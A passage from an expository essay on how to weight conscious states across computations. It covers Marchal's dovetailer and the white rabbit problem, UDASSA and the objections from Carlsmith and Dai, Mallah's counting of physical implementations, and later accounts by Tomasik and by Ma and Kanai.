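Part of the difficulty is the number of histories. A short program can print 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so on. It never finishes an infinite sequence, but it eventually prints every finite beginning of every infinite sequence. These infinite sequences are as numerous as the real numbers, which are too many to list, and Marchal argues that the dovetailer's infinite histories are too. Schmidhuber called this "nonsense" because the dovetailer's outputs are countable. Marchal replied that the dovetailer never lists all the histories, but that they all matter from the first-person view, because a person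 can't notice how long the dovetailer takes to extend one.

With so many histories, weighting each one and adding up the results is no longer possible. For example, any particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, but the set of all sequences that begin with heads has probability one half. Marchal would likewise have to assign weights to groups of histories, and he doesn't say how much weight each group should get.

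Marchal asks which statements about the next experience are certain. He imagines interviewing a machine that can reason about arithmetic and its own proofs, and that never proves anything false. Bp means "the machine can prove p". Marchal treats each continuation of a person as a consistent addition to what the person already believes, just as the traveller to Helsinki only gains the belief that they have arrived. Anything the machine can already prove is therefore true in every continuation. For example, if a traveller knows that both copies will get a cup of coffee, "I will get coffee" holds in every continuation, but "I will be in Moscow" holds in only one.

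Provability alone is not enough for certainty. If there were no continuations at all, every statement would hold in all of them, including both "I will get coffee" and "I will not get coffee". The machine can't rule this out, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent machine of this kind from proving its own consistency. Marchal therefore treats p as certain if

Bp and not B(not p),

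so the machine must be able to prove p and unable to prove its opposite. It follows that p and its opposite can't both be certain, as one would expect if certainty means a probability of one.

Marchal then limits the basic statements to those of the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a machine can check P(n) for any given n. One example is "this program reaches this state after some number of steps". If such a statement is true, the dovetailer will eventually confirm it. In 1976, the logician Robert Solovay found one formal system for everything such a machine can prove about its own provability and another for everything that is true about that provability. Each system has a mechanical test for whether a formula belongs to it. Marchal can therefore work out the laws of certainty without knowing any weights.

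By one of these laws, if a basic statement p is true, it is certain that p is possible, where "possible" means that the opposite of p is not certain. In 1974, the logician Robert Goldblatt translated a minimal form of quantum logic into a system that has the same law as its main axiom. Quantum logic deals with yes-or-no measurements on quantum systems, for which the usual rules for combining "and" with "or" can fail. Marchal sees the match as a first sign that physics could arise from a machine's view of its own continuations.

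The match is inexact, because in Goldblatt's system every theorem is also certain, while Marchal allows his logics to break this rule. He also tries two other definitions. One requires p to be provable and true, and the other adds truth to the definition above. The three definitions lead to different quantum-like logics. Marchal left open whether any of these logics violates Bell's inequalities, as real quantum systems do. These inequalities limit the correlations between distant measurements in classical theories.

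The larger gap is that a logic of certainty has no probabilities between 0 and 1. It separates statements that hold in every continuation from those that fail in at least one, so it doesn't distinguish a 99.9% chance from a 0.1% chance. If the pen turns into a bird in even one continuation, its fall is not certain. John von Neumann had hoped to get all the probabilities of quantum mechanics from its logic but, as Marchal recounts, was never satisfied with the logics he found. Without these intermediate probabilities, Marchal can't say that pens usually fall, so he needs them even more than von Neumann did.

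### White rabbits

In Marchal's book, the dropped object is a pencil, which in some histories rises into the air and becomes a flying pig or a white rabbit. The rabbit comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, and contributors to the Everything List call all such events "white rabbits". The white rabbit problem is to explain why these disorderly continuations don't outweigh the orderly ones if every program runs. Standish links the problem to the philosopher John Leslie, who asked what would stop our orderly universe from suddenly becoming disorderly if all possible universes exist.

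Schmidhuber's way of counting programs shows that fewer than one in a thousand of the n-bit strings that could describe the next part of a history have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Almost all the others look like noise. If every string had equal weight, nobody could learn anything from the past.

Giving short programs more weight is an obvious way to avoid this. Standish considers air molecules that form a fire-breathing dragon. A description of the dragon would have to specify the states of about 10<sup>30</sup> molecules, while the big bang and the laws of physics take comparatively little information to describe. Each extra bit halves the weight, so any particular dragon is extraordinarily unlikely.

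Dragons could still be likely as a group, even if each one is unlikely. If a bizarre continuation takes 20 extra bits to describe, its weight is about a million times smaller than that of the orderly one, but there may be a million such continuations. Schmidhuber encounters a version of this problem in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Under one of the weightings he studies, the combined probability of the most complex histories doesn't shrink to zero, so an observer has some chance of ending up in one of the most complex universes compatible with their existence.

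Standish has an answer for at least some of these histories. Evolution has made people good at recognising patterns in spite of errors, because they had to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly. They ignore most of the bits in a description, so every simple world comes with a huge number of random variations that look the same to them. These variations add to the weight of the orderly worlds. This works well for details that nobody notices, but for a rabbit that anyone would notice, Standish still has to rely on the length of its description.

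He doesn't apply the 2016 formula to the problem, and as it stands the formula does badly. Every class has a weight of at least D, because every dovetailer counts in full for every class. Suppose that D is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, and that the programs that simulate Ann directly contribute 2<sup>−1,100</sup> to the falling pen and 2<sup>−2,000</sup> to a rabbit. Without the dovetailers, the pen would be 2<sup>900</sup> times as likely to fall as to become the rabbit. With them, the two weights are

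2<sup>−1,000</sup> + 2<sup>−1,100</sup> and 2<sup>−1,000</sup> + 2<sup>−2,000</sup>,

which are almost equal. These figures are invented, but a dovetailer may well be shorter than the programs for most single histories, as Schmidhuber pointed out. Since a pen can misbehave in many more ways than it can fall, Ann should expect something close to the white noise that worried Marchal. If each dovetailer instead divides its weight among the programs it runs, this problem disappears and the lengths of the direct programs decide the matter.

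Schmidhuber told Marchal in 1999 that there was no need to sum over infinitely many computations, since most of a universe's probability lies in its shortest program. He thinks most alternative futures are much less likely than others. In 2007 Marchal was still objecting that the sum has to include every computation that reaches a person's present state.

Schmidhuber and Marchal are partly addressing different questions. Schmidhuber's claim rests on a theorem about programs that output exactly the same string. Ann's state can occur in programs that simulate different universes and output different strings, so the theorem doesn't reduce Marchal's sum to a single program. But Schmidhuber at least has a rule for assigning probabilities. When he asked which distribution Marchal had in mind, Marchal said that there are other ways to quantify uncertainty, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, in which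 not believing a statement need not mean disbelieving it. Schmidhuber replied that this theory works with sets of ordinary probability distributions, so it is no alternative to them.

Marchal also suggested that white rabbits might disappear because they are so numerous that they cancel one another. Paths can cancel in Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics because their contributions can have opposite signs. In Standish's and Schmidhuber's sums, however, every term is positive, so another program that produces a rabbit can only make the rabbit more likely. Marchal would need a reason for some computations to count negatively, and the dovetailer doesn't provide one.

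In 2011, a contributor called "Digital Physics" sided with Schmidhuber, arguing that only the program for an individual history helps to predict that history. Marchal said that white rabbits are "deep", the physicist Charles Bennett's term for things that even short programs take a very long time to produce. Digital Physics pointed out that video games contain white rabbits whose programs are both short and fast. Marchal answered that a lasting hallucination in a human mind is different. This is plausible, since the program has to produce the person as well as the rabbit. But Marchal also says that delays make no difference to what people should expect, so it is unclear why a long running time should make the rabbit less likely.

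In the same exchange, Marchal predicted that histories will be orderly above the level of detail at which the doctor would have to copy the brain, and random below it. A person's state leaves the finer details open, so its continuations include every variation of them. That would explain why people see randomness when they look closely enough at electrons, but he would still have to explain the order above that level, which is the white rabbit problem.

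Any weight that removes the rabbits may have been chosen because it removes them. Paddy Leahy, another contributor to the list, complained in 2005 that people can get any answer they like by picking the right measure. He suspected that the inhabitants of a very complex universe would find it "natural" to favour complexity. Finney replied that mathematicians had invented the weighting in favour of short programs decades earlier, to study for its own sake, but he admitted that the case for it was "far from iron-clad".

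Finney also wondered whether our universe is as simple as this weighting predicts. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules, and Finney thought that intelligence might evolve even there. The laws of our universe seem far more complex. He concluded that if short programs have most of the weight, either our universe is much simpler than we think or worlds as simple as the Game of Life can't produce living beings.

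## Weighting a state by the length of the programs that output it

Standish's formula counts a program if it ever passes through a conscious state, so every dovetailer counts in full for every state. Wei Dai and Hal Finney had already worked out a weighting that avoids this by counting only programs that output a description of the state and nothing else. A dovetailer doesn't single Ann out, so it adds to her weight only when combined with instructions for finding her.

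In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) invited people to join the Everything List and suggested topics that included what probabilities to assign to the universes one might be in. Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) later summarized the answer that he and Dai had developed. The name, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption", is now usually written UDASSA. The literature is still small: the *UDASSA* page on the online forum LessWrong lists ten posts, the latest from August 2026.

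### From strings to probabilities

Finney treats a conscious state as a string of information. He imagines scanning the brain of a man who is eating chocolate ice cream and listening to Beethoven's Fifth on his thirtieth birthday, removing everything that doesn't affect the experience, and writing down the rest in a standard format. The weight of the resulting string x is its algorithmic probability, the chance that a universal machine fed random bits will output it:

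m(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>.

The sum runs over every program p that outputs x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The machine from the last section has only the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. Suppose program 0 outputs the number 3, programs 10 and 110 output Ann's state, and program 111 outputs Bob's. The number 3 then has weight 1/2, Ann's state has weight 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and Bob's has weight 1/8.

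Each program has only one output, so the weights of all strings add up to no more than 1. They can therefore serve as the probabilities of being in one state rather than another, unlike Standish's weights, which add up to infinity. The shortest program that outputs a string usually contributes the most to its weight. Ann's state, for example, has complexity K = 2, and her two-bit program supplies two thirds of her weight. In general, m(x) equals 2<sup>−K(x)</sup> up to a constant factor that depends on the machine but not on x.

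The other half of the theory is Bostrom's Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, modified so that a state's weight sets its chance of being drawn. In the example, however, the number 3 has the highest chance of being drawn. Finney admits in his *Summary of UDASSA* that the theory seems to allow this, and responds by considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. With that restriction, Ann's chance is 3/4 and Bob's is 1/4. But program length can't distinguish minds from numbers or tables, so the theory needs a separate account of which strings are conscious.

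### Simulating a world and finding someone in it

Suppose that Ann's state is a million bits long. A program that simply lists the bits has a length of about a million, so it contributes 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup> to her weight. Finney suspected that most of the weight of people like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part simulates a universe from its laws and starting conditions. The second part is a locator, which finds one mind in that universe and writes out its state. If the world takes 1,000 bits and the locator 300, the program contributes

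2<sup>−(1,000 + 300)</sup> = 2<sup>−1,300</sup>.

This is 2<sup>998,700</sup> times as much as the bare list.

The figure of 300 bits is reasonable for the location alone. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10<sup>80</sup> cubic metres and a brain takes up about a litre, so the universe contains roughly 2<sup>278</sup> brain-sized places. Choosing a tenth of a second since the big bang takes about 62 more bits. The locator must also translate the simulation's raw output, perhaps at a scale far smaller than an atom, into firing neurons. Finney thought that the whole locator might take less than 1,000 bits. It could only be that short if it identified neurons by some general rule, because a list of their positions would be far longer than Ann's million bits. Nobody has written such a rule, but even a locator of 100,000 bits would be far shorter than the bare list of Ann's million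 bits.

Short programs that produce everything don't distort the weights, because the length of a two-part program includes its locator. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print Ann's state, written as an enormous number, but the locator would need about a million bits to specify which number is hers. A dovetailer has the same problem, since the locator must specify which of its programs to look in.

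### When copies count

According to Issa Rice's notes, *UDASSA*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano independently reached the same theory in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). Christiano observes that people usually favour simple universes and then use a different rule to count the observers in each. He instead applies the preference for simplicity directly to experiences.

Copies then add weight without a separate rule. If Ann's state occurs in N places, each with its own 300-bit locator, N different programs output it and its weight is about

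N × 2<sup>−1,300</sup>.

With 1,024 copies, the weight is 2<sup>−1,290</sup>, the same as if her program were ten bits shorter. The weight is assigned to the type of experience, but it grows with the number of tokens of that type. Astronomers can therefore treat a reading of 2.7 kelvin as evidence about the temperature without deciding whether identical brains have one experience or many.

But copies add weight only if each is easy to find separately. Suppose a machine makes 1,024 copies of Ann, and the shortest way to find one is to find the machine and then give the copy's number. The number adds ten bits to each locator, so all the copies together weigh 1,024 × 2<sup>−1,310</sup> = 2<sup>−1,300</sup>, as much as one Ann.

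The same ambiguity affects the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. If the programs that output her three waking states are equally long, the chance of heads is 1/3. If the program for each tails waking needs an extra bit to specify which waking it is, the chance is 1/2. Rice doesn't know which answer the theory implies. He also points out that Beauty's three states may be the same string, and then the theory gives that string a weight but gives no probability for heads.

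Christiano considers a computer that is two atoms thick and can be split into two computers, each one atom thick and each running the same simulated mind. He wants the split to make no difference, so he supposes that each layer has one short program that points to it, both before and after the split. The thick computer therefore gives its mind twice the weight that a thin one would. Dai asked whether anyone would be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut down the simulation. Another reader suggested that the program might follow the computer through time instead of pointing to a layer, in which case thickness would hardly matter.

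### Clocks, rocks and encrypted minds

Some philosophers have argued that any object can be said to carry out any computation. One can label a clock's first state as Ann's first state, its second as her second, and so on, and could do the same with the vibrating atoms in a rock. The usual answer is that to carry out a computation, an object must also be set up to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Kanai and Ma's rule includes this requirement.

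Finney instead asks how long a program would have to be to turn the clock's states into Ann's. The clock's ticking contains no information about her, so the program would have to include her whole description. It would need about 1,000 bits to simulate the universe, 300 to find the clock and 1,000,000 to translate its states. The program would contribute 2<sup>−1,001,300</sup>, even less than the bare list does, so the clock adds practically nothing to Ann's weight.

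On this view, implementation is a matter of degree. The clock's contribution is tiny but not zero, so claiming that the clock is not conscious at all requires a further principle. Finney's method also gives a recording of Ann's brain about as much weight as a live run, because both need only a short translation.

Rice applies the same reasoning to a simulated mind that runs in encrypted form. Some methods compute with encrypted data without decrypting it, and to anyone without the key the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. If the key exists somewhere in the universe, a program can find it and decode the mind. A second 300-bit locator, for the key, would lower the weight from 2<sup>−1,300</sup> to 2<sup>−1,600</sup>. Destroying the key wouldn't change much, since the program can get it from an earlier moment of the simulation. And because running time doesn't affect the weight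 in this theory, a program that tried every key until the result looked orderly might be even shorter.

### Large, slow and long-lived minds

A mind takes fewer bits to locate if it is larger or slower. Suppose someone moves from a one-litre brain to a computer of one cubic millimetre. The computer is a million times smaller, so it takes about 20 more bits to locate. If it also runs 1,000 times as fast, each state lasts a thousandth as long, which adds another 10 bits. Each state then has about a billionth of its former weight. The faster mind goes through 1,000 times as many states per hour, so its speed doesn't change the total weight of an hour of real time, but it does reduce the total weight of a given amount of thinking. Finney tentatively accepted these results and remarked that uploading oneself to a tiny, fast computer might be like taking a large chance of dying.

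Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, turned such results into predictions. If people learn to miniaturise or speed up minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves with one, unless such minds are numerous enough to make up for their low weight. We should almost never find ourselves as a million-year-old caveman, even though a longer life contains more states, because so few histories contain such a caveman. There also shouldn't be vastly more aliens, future people or conscious animals than people today, since we would then probably have been one of them. If insects are conscious, they already count against the prediction about animals, because they vastly outnumber people.

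### Infinite universes

In an infinite universe, Ann may have infinitely many copies, so, as in Müller's example, they can't all be equally probable. Christiano points out that UDASSA doesn't require equal probabilities. Distant copies have longer locators, so their weights shrink and the total stays finite.

He hoped that this would also deal with Boltzmann brains, brains that form when particles drift together by chance. If the universe lasts forever in a state of disorder, it may eventually contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains with the same experiences as Ann, but only one Ann who was born and grew up. Under equal weighting, she should conclude that she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

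In May 2026, David Matolcsi argued that a locator for a Boltzmann brain would be so long that all Boltzmann brains together would have negligible weight. A reader called Kaarel pointed out that the locator can first find the ordinary Ann and then search the later disorder for the first exact match. This takes only a few more instructions than finding Ann alone, however long the search lasts. Matolcsi agreed and supposed that the difference might be 20 bits, which would give Boltzmann brains about a millionth of the ordinary weight. That is still small enough to ignore for most purposes, but astronomically larger than his original argument implied.

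The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics makes the locator longer, because the locator also has to specify which branch Ann is in, and the branches multiply with every quantum event. Finney feared that the locator would become longer than the bare list, so that a many-worlds universe would add almost nothing to anyone's weight. He considered the possibility that our universe instead has a single history, in which a short formula produces apparently random events and everything since the big bang is predetermined.

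Christiano's less drastic solution is to let the program choose a branch at random, using the ordinary quantum probabilities. If 400,000 of Ann's million bits record the results of events like fair coin tosses, the chance of drawing a branch with those results is 2<sup>−400,000</sup>, and the program contributes about 2<sup>−401,300</sup>. Branches that differ only in ways that don't affect Ann's state all produce the same string, so the choice among them doesn't lower her weight. Her weight is much lower than 2<sup>−1,300</sup>, but still far higher than it would be with the bare list.

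Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, asks how quantum branches can cancel each other if probabilities come from counting programs. He proposes counting the programs that output an experience instead of counting physical copies, and interpreting the complex numbers of quantum theory as coefficients in a compressed description. He associates these coefficients with changes in information, which can be negative, unlike counts. His approach may be a better starting point than Marchal's hope that white rabbits cancel out, though it concerns quantum states rather than arbitrary programs.

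### What no program can compute

Nobody can calculate these weights exactly. One can approximate them by running more programs for longer and adding up those that have output a given string, but a program still running might yet produce it. Finney at first thought approximations would be good enough. He later noticed that if the weights determine what we experience, an uncomputable formula affects our lives, although he had just been arguing that we can't interact with anything truly infinite.

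The theory also gives zero weight to anything that no program can produce. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who sell black boxes that supposedly determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do. Human scientists test a sample and find no mistakes, but an AI programmed with UDASSA forbids the sale because it considers such boxes impossible and every correct answer a coincidence.

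A box might still give the correct answers for all programs up to some length S. Dai calculates that the AI would initially give this a probability of about 2<sup>−S</sup>, since the answers contain about S bits of information that can't be compressed. Even after the box has passed every test up to length S, the AI gives it only a 2<sup>−100</sup> chance of succeeding up to length S + 100. Most people would become more confident as the successes continued.

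Finney replied that anyone who accepts the theory should conclude that the aliens are cheating, just as they would if the aliens claimed to have a statement that was both true and false. This reply is consistent, but it means no amount of testing could persuade a believer that such a box exists. Dai had tried measuring complexity by the length of a description in set theory instead of the length of a program. That measure allows for the aliens' boxes, but it gives zero weight to a device that can decide every statement of set theory.

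### Being easy to find

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the most detailed critique of UDASSA in 2021. He imagines a million people called Joe waking in identical rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. If a locator has to contain the room number in binary, it needs one digit for room 1 and four for room 10. On the machine Carlsmith uses, each extra digit makes a program a third as likely, so a Joe should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

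With only rooms 1 and 2, the chances are 3/4 and 1/4. Someone offers each Joe 30 dollars if he is in room 1, in return for 70 dollars if he is in room 2. The expected gain is

(3/4 × 30) − (1/4 × 70) = 5 dollars,

so both accept. Together they lose 40 dollars every time. Carlsmith can't see why a number on a door should make anyone so confident of being behind it.

A defender can reply that the shortest locator probably wouldn't use door numbers and might give the Joes almost equal weight. But then the theory loses some of its appeal. If there are infinitely many Joes, some must have much less weight than others, and Carlsmith doubts that the differences could be large enough to handle infinite cases yet harmless in ordinary ones. Rice points out that a person's weight may also change as they walk around a park, depending on their distance from the point the locator measures from, although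 they never feel any less real.

Matolcsi (2026) takes this weighting to an extreme. A civilisation could raise the weight of its own experiences by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "the people near the largest obelisk" is a short description, and its rivals would have to build larger ones. People could also write out the program for an ideal world and put copies of it across many galaxies. A short program could then find the most common text in the universe and run it, which would give weight to the experiences in that world even if nobody ever ran the text as a program.

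Carlsmith's other main objection is that nobody knows which locators are shortest. The shortest might sample atoms, computers, or observers. A locator that picks at random from the observers in a world would give Sleeping Beauty a 1/2 probability of heads, while other locators would give 1/3. He also questions whether the shortest program divides into a world and a locator, since it might use the same bits for both. Finally, he asks why we don't find ourselves as quarks, if a quark is easier to describe in the language of physics than an observer is.

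These doubts affect some of the theory's results more than others. The comparison between an orderly world and a bare list involves hundreds of thousands of bits, so a mistake of a few hundred bits in the locator makes no difference. But the results about copies, thick computers and Sleeping Beauty can depend on a single bit. They also depend on the choice of machine, as Standish's weights do. Finney hoped that one universal machine would someday stand out as the natural standard, but admitted this was unlikely.

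### Why Dai gave the theory up

In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) describes a prisoner whom a mad scientist has uploaded to a computer. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of the prisoner, all running in lockstep. He then asks the prisoner whether the die landed on 0, and any copies give the same answer. A correct guess wins financial support for the prisoner's family.

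One of the ten equally likely outcomes contains 91 prisoners, and the other nine contain one each. If every copy counts equally, the prisoner should therefore be 91% sure that the die landed on 0. But the family gets the money in one outcome if the prisoner guesses 0, and in nine if the prisoner guesses "not 0". Dai would guess "not 0", and he concluded that the weight of one's own state is irrelevant to the decision.

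Finney agreed about the guess but not the conclusion. He suggested that if the 91 copies lived separate lives for a few days, most people would agree that the prisoner was probably one of the 91, and would still guess "not 0" for the family's sake. Dai answered that if we end up ignoring the probability, there is no reason to calculate it.

The dispute depends partly on who gets the reward. Stathis Papaioannou, another contributor to the list, pointed out that the scientist copies the prisoner but not the family. If each prisoner who guessed correctly got a chocolate bar instead, guessing 0 would yield 91 bars over the ten outcomes and "not 0" would yield nine. Dai's case shows that the weights don't always guide action, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong basis for the prisoner's beliefs. It also isn't clear that UDASSA implies the 91% figure. When Dai reposted his argument in *“UDT2”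 and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019), a reader noted that specifying one of the copies might take about log<sub>2</sub> 90 extra bits, which would bring the probability back to about 10%.

Dai also objected to the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, and he couldn't imagine what would justify choosing one of them. He had also come to realise that only a small part of mathematics is computable, and he saw no good reason to assume the rest doesn't exist. He moved on to updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates choices by their outcomes without first asking which observer it is.

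He noticed another gap when he commented on Christiano's work in 2011. If someone makes a copy of you, and later a copy of that copy, UDASSA gives each resulting state a weight. But it doesn't determine whether you should expect to remain the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3, because it doesn't link one state to the next. Müller's *Law without law* uses the same mathematics to assign chances to the next state instead.

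Dai suggested that weights could express how much a person cares about different outcomes. Matolcsi considered a similar view in 2026, but saw no reason to care most about worlds with short programs and thought he might as well favour dramatic ones. Carlsmith thinks that caring less about people because they are harder to locate would be a strange kind of prejudice, since their suffering is just as real. If weights are only degrees of care, a state's low weight is not evidence that it lacks consciousness.

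## Weighting a state by counting its physical implementations

UDASSA counts the programs that output a description of Ann's state, so a copy of Ann adds weight only if a short program can find it. The physicist Jacques Mallah proposed a more direct method in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), which makes the weight of an experience proportional to the number of times the physical world carries out the corresponding computation. If one laptop runs Ann's mind and two run Bob's, Bob's experience has twice the weight of Ann's, however hard the laptops are to find.

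Mallah's weight is an amount of experience. He calculates the chance of being in a given state by dividing that state's weight by the total weight of all the states in the reference class. If A, B and C have equal weights and C dies, the chance of being A rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing has happened to A. Mallah concludes that weight is the basic quantity and that chance follows from it.

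### Defining an implementation

Mallah describes a computation as a set of variables, a rule for how they change, a starting state and a number of steps. He calls the computation a run of its rule. To implement the run, a physical system needs a mapping that translates its physical states into values of the variables and its initial state into the computation's starting state. The laws of physics must also guarantee that the variables would obey the rule from every other starting state the mapping covers. Mallah's later paper, *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, treats a run as one pass through the sequence of states that follows from the starting state. The run ends early if the machine enters a state outside the mapping, for example because someone spilled coffee on it.

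These conditions are too weak unless something restricts the mapping. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. He used the same kind of labelling that let a clock's states stand for Ann's, and it works for a rock or anything else that never repeats an exact physical state.

Chalmers (1996) argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails but shows that computationalists need a better account of implementation. The usual extra requirement is that a system would also behave correctly from starting states that never occur. This excludes the rock, whose labels cover only what it actually did. But Chalmers found that a clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet this requirement. The dial's position stands for the starting state.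 If the dial points to 7, the successive clock readings stand for whatever states the program would go through from starting state 7, and likewise for every other position. Labelled this way, the clock and dial can satisfy any program's rules from every starting state.

Chalmers therefore required a computation to have several parts, each mapped to a different region of space. This excludes the clock and dial, but he knew of other false implementations that it doesn't exclude, and Mallah found one in an ordinary weighing scale. Five weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grams each have their own place on the scale, and every combination moves the pointer to a different position, from 0 to 31. If positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on are labelled "prime" and the rest "not prime", the pointer lands on the correct label for all 32 combinations. The scale's parts are also in different places, so it seems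 to have computed which numbers are prime. If the absence of the 1 and 16 gram weights, rather than their presence, stands for the digit 1, even the empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

The scale only adds weights, and all the information about primes is in the labels. Mallah's solution is to limit the information that a mapping can use. The physical quantity that stands for a result must not reveal more about the earlier values that led to it than the result itself does. The pointer fails this test because it shows exactly which weights are on the scale, while the answer "prime" does not. The quantity that stands for one variable must also not reveal the current values of the others.

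Mallah makes exceptions for some structured systems. He also has to assume that the physical world has one basic description, such as the positions and velocities of its particles, because otherwise anyone could get the unwanted implementations back by redescribing the physics. The count therefore depends on more than the computation, since a different basic description could change the number.

The forum post *Abandoning functionalism* quotes a different kind of test from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which applies to the claim that a waterfall plays chess under a suitable mapping. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that can consult a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good program that can't, and that needs similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess. Finney similarly answers the rock example by arguing that the translation would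 have to contain Ann's whole description.

A comment on *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects that a mapping is inert, so if any computing happens, it must be in the object. An abstract mapping is inert, but that doesn't show that the object computes anything. Somebody had to know the primes to write the scale's labels, and the scale did none of that work.

### Counting each implementation once

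Suppose a laptop imitates an old games console, and the console's program simulates Ann. The laptop then implements both the console's computation and Ann's. If both counted as conscious, Ann's experience would count twice. Mallah therefore counts only "fundamental" conscious computations, which are conscious for some reason other than simulating another conscious computation. The console's computation doesn't qualify, so Ann counts once. If a person with superhuman patience simulated Ann in their imagination, both would count, because the person would be conscious anyway.

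A harder problem is that a single machine allows many mappings. Imagine a computer whose switches can take any whole value from −10 to 10 but take only the values −4 and +4 during the run. The computer treats negative values as one symbol and positive values as the other. A mapping can cover every magnitude from 1 to 10, only 4, or only 3, 4 and 9. Any set of magnitudes that includes 4 works, and there are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 such sets. If each mapping were a separate implementation, this machine would have 512 times as much experience as a machine with only one possible magnitude. Mallah remarks that a being with large switches could then demand as many votes as a whole population.

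He therefore counts only independent implementations. Under the looser of his two tests, implementations are independent if someone could have started each in any of its states, whatever the states of the others. One laptop could start with Ann at breakfast while another starts with Ann at dinner, so two laptops count as two. The 512 mappings all use the same switches and can't start in different states, so they count as one. The stricter test applies the limits on information that Mallah also uses for the variables within a computation. Under either test, the weight is the largest possible number of independent implementations, so it doesn't depend on which mappings someone chooses.

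Under the many-worlds interpretation, the result of counting implementations can be checked against quantum experiments. These agree with the Born rule, by which the probability of an outcome is the square of a number called its amplitude. Suppose Ann measures a particle that has a 90% probability of going left. Afterwards, she sees it go left in one branch and right in another. If each branch contains the same number of independent implementations of Ann, counting them gives her an even chance of seeing either outcome. Repeated experiments would quickly show that this is wrong.

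Mallah didn't know whether a proper count would give equal numbers, but he thought it might. In that case, he wrote, either physics or the computational theory of mind would have to change. One could give branches with larger amplitudes more weight because they are in some sense physically larger, but Mallah admitted that this assumes the rule it was supposed to explain. He called the correct weighting an open question. He deserves credit for a theory that risks conflicting with physics. Christiano's locator avoids that risk by using the ordinary quantum probabilities to choose a branch from the start.

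### Weighting the interpretations instead

Mallah's limits either admit a mapping or exclude it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, proposes to admit every mapping and give the far-fetched ones little weight. He calls a mapping i of a physical system p an interpretation, and writes c(p, i) for the computation it finds there. If V(c) is the moral value of a computation, the value of the system is

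Σ w(p, i) V(c(p, i)),

where the sum runs over all interpretations and their weights w(p, i) add up to 1. A system can therefore count partly as one computation and partly as another.

One of Tomasik's examples is a machine that receives 0001 twice and outputs 0010. In binary, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If the digits are read from right to left, it has turned two 8s into a 4. If 0 and 1 swap meanings, it has turned two 14s into a 13. Addition seems the simplest interpretation, and Tomasik suggests weighting each interpretation in proportion to 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into those of the computation. He would also favour interpretations under which the system behaves reliably and would have responded correctly to other inputs.

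Weighting by simplicity solves the rock problem, but it gives trivial computations far more weight than Ann's. For example, one can divide the history of anything into "before noon" and "after noon", which is an extremely simple and reliable implementation of a machine that goes from its first state to its second. Tomasik could give such computations almost no moral value, but he also considers accepting that together they matter most, because they occur everywhere in physics.

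He also considers choosing interpretations the way scientists choose theories, by how simple they are and how well they predict the system's behaviour. But with enough data, the best interpretation might be the laws of physics, which would be accurate but would no longer identify Ann's mind.

Tomasik doesn't think there is an objective fact about which systems are conscious, so his weights express how much to care about a system under each interpretation. The weights don't determine how to count copies. Two laptops running Ann can have twice the value of one if they are separate systems. If they form a single system, its weights still add up to 1, and the total value doubles only if V is already twice as high for two Anns as for one.

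### Fixing the computation without an interpreter

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that computation does. They set two conditions for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. First, the property must stay the same when things are renamed. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone calls it, but one side of a coin is "heads" only by convention. Second, the system's variables must constrain one another and respond in characteristic ways if someone changes them. A strip of two metals that bends when heated has a definite response, but it fails this condition because it has only one relevant variable.

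Ma and Kanai divide identifying a computation into three choices. The first is how to label the system's states. Someone can read the same voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as share prices, and the choice is arbitrary because it predicts nothing about the system. The second is the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. A scientist can get this choice wrong, because the resulting description may predict effects that don't occur. The third is the level of detail. One way to settle it is to find the level at which the present state, after an intervention, best predicts the next. Ma and Kanai argue that the system's own behaviour determines the level once the other choices and a criterion are fixed.

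This is a good answer to the claim that a rock implements everything, but it is less useful for counting. One scientist could draw a single boundary around both of the laptops that run Ann, and another could draw one around each. Both descriptions predict the laptops' behaviour correctly, so no experiment could determine how many systems there are. Ma and Kanai also acknowledge that different criteria may select different levels of detail.

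They don't claim that any computation is conscious, and their conditions don't show it either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a system's causal organisation doesn't depend on observers, but argues that consciousness consists in the metabolism of a living, self-maintaining body. If that is correct, Ann's implementations would have no experience, however precisely they were counted.

### Slicing a computer in half

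In the Slicing Problem, a thought experiment by Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, the number of computers changes while the amount of matter stays the same. It uses a computer that runs on water, where a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe stands for 0.

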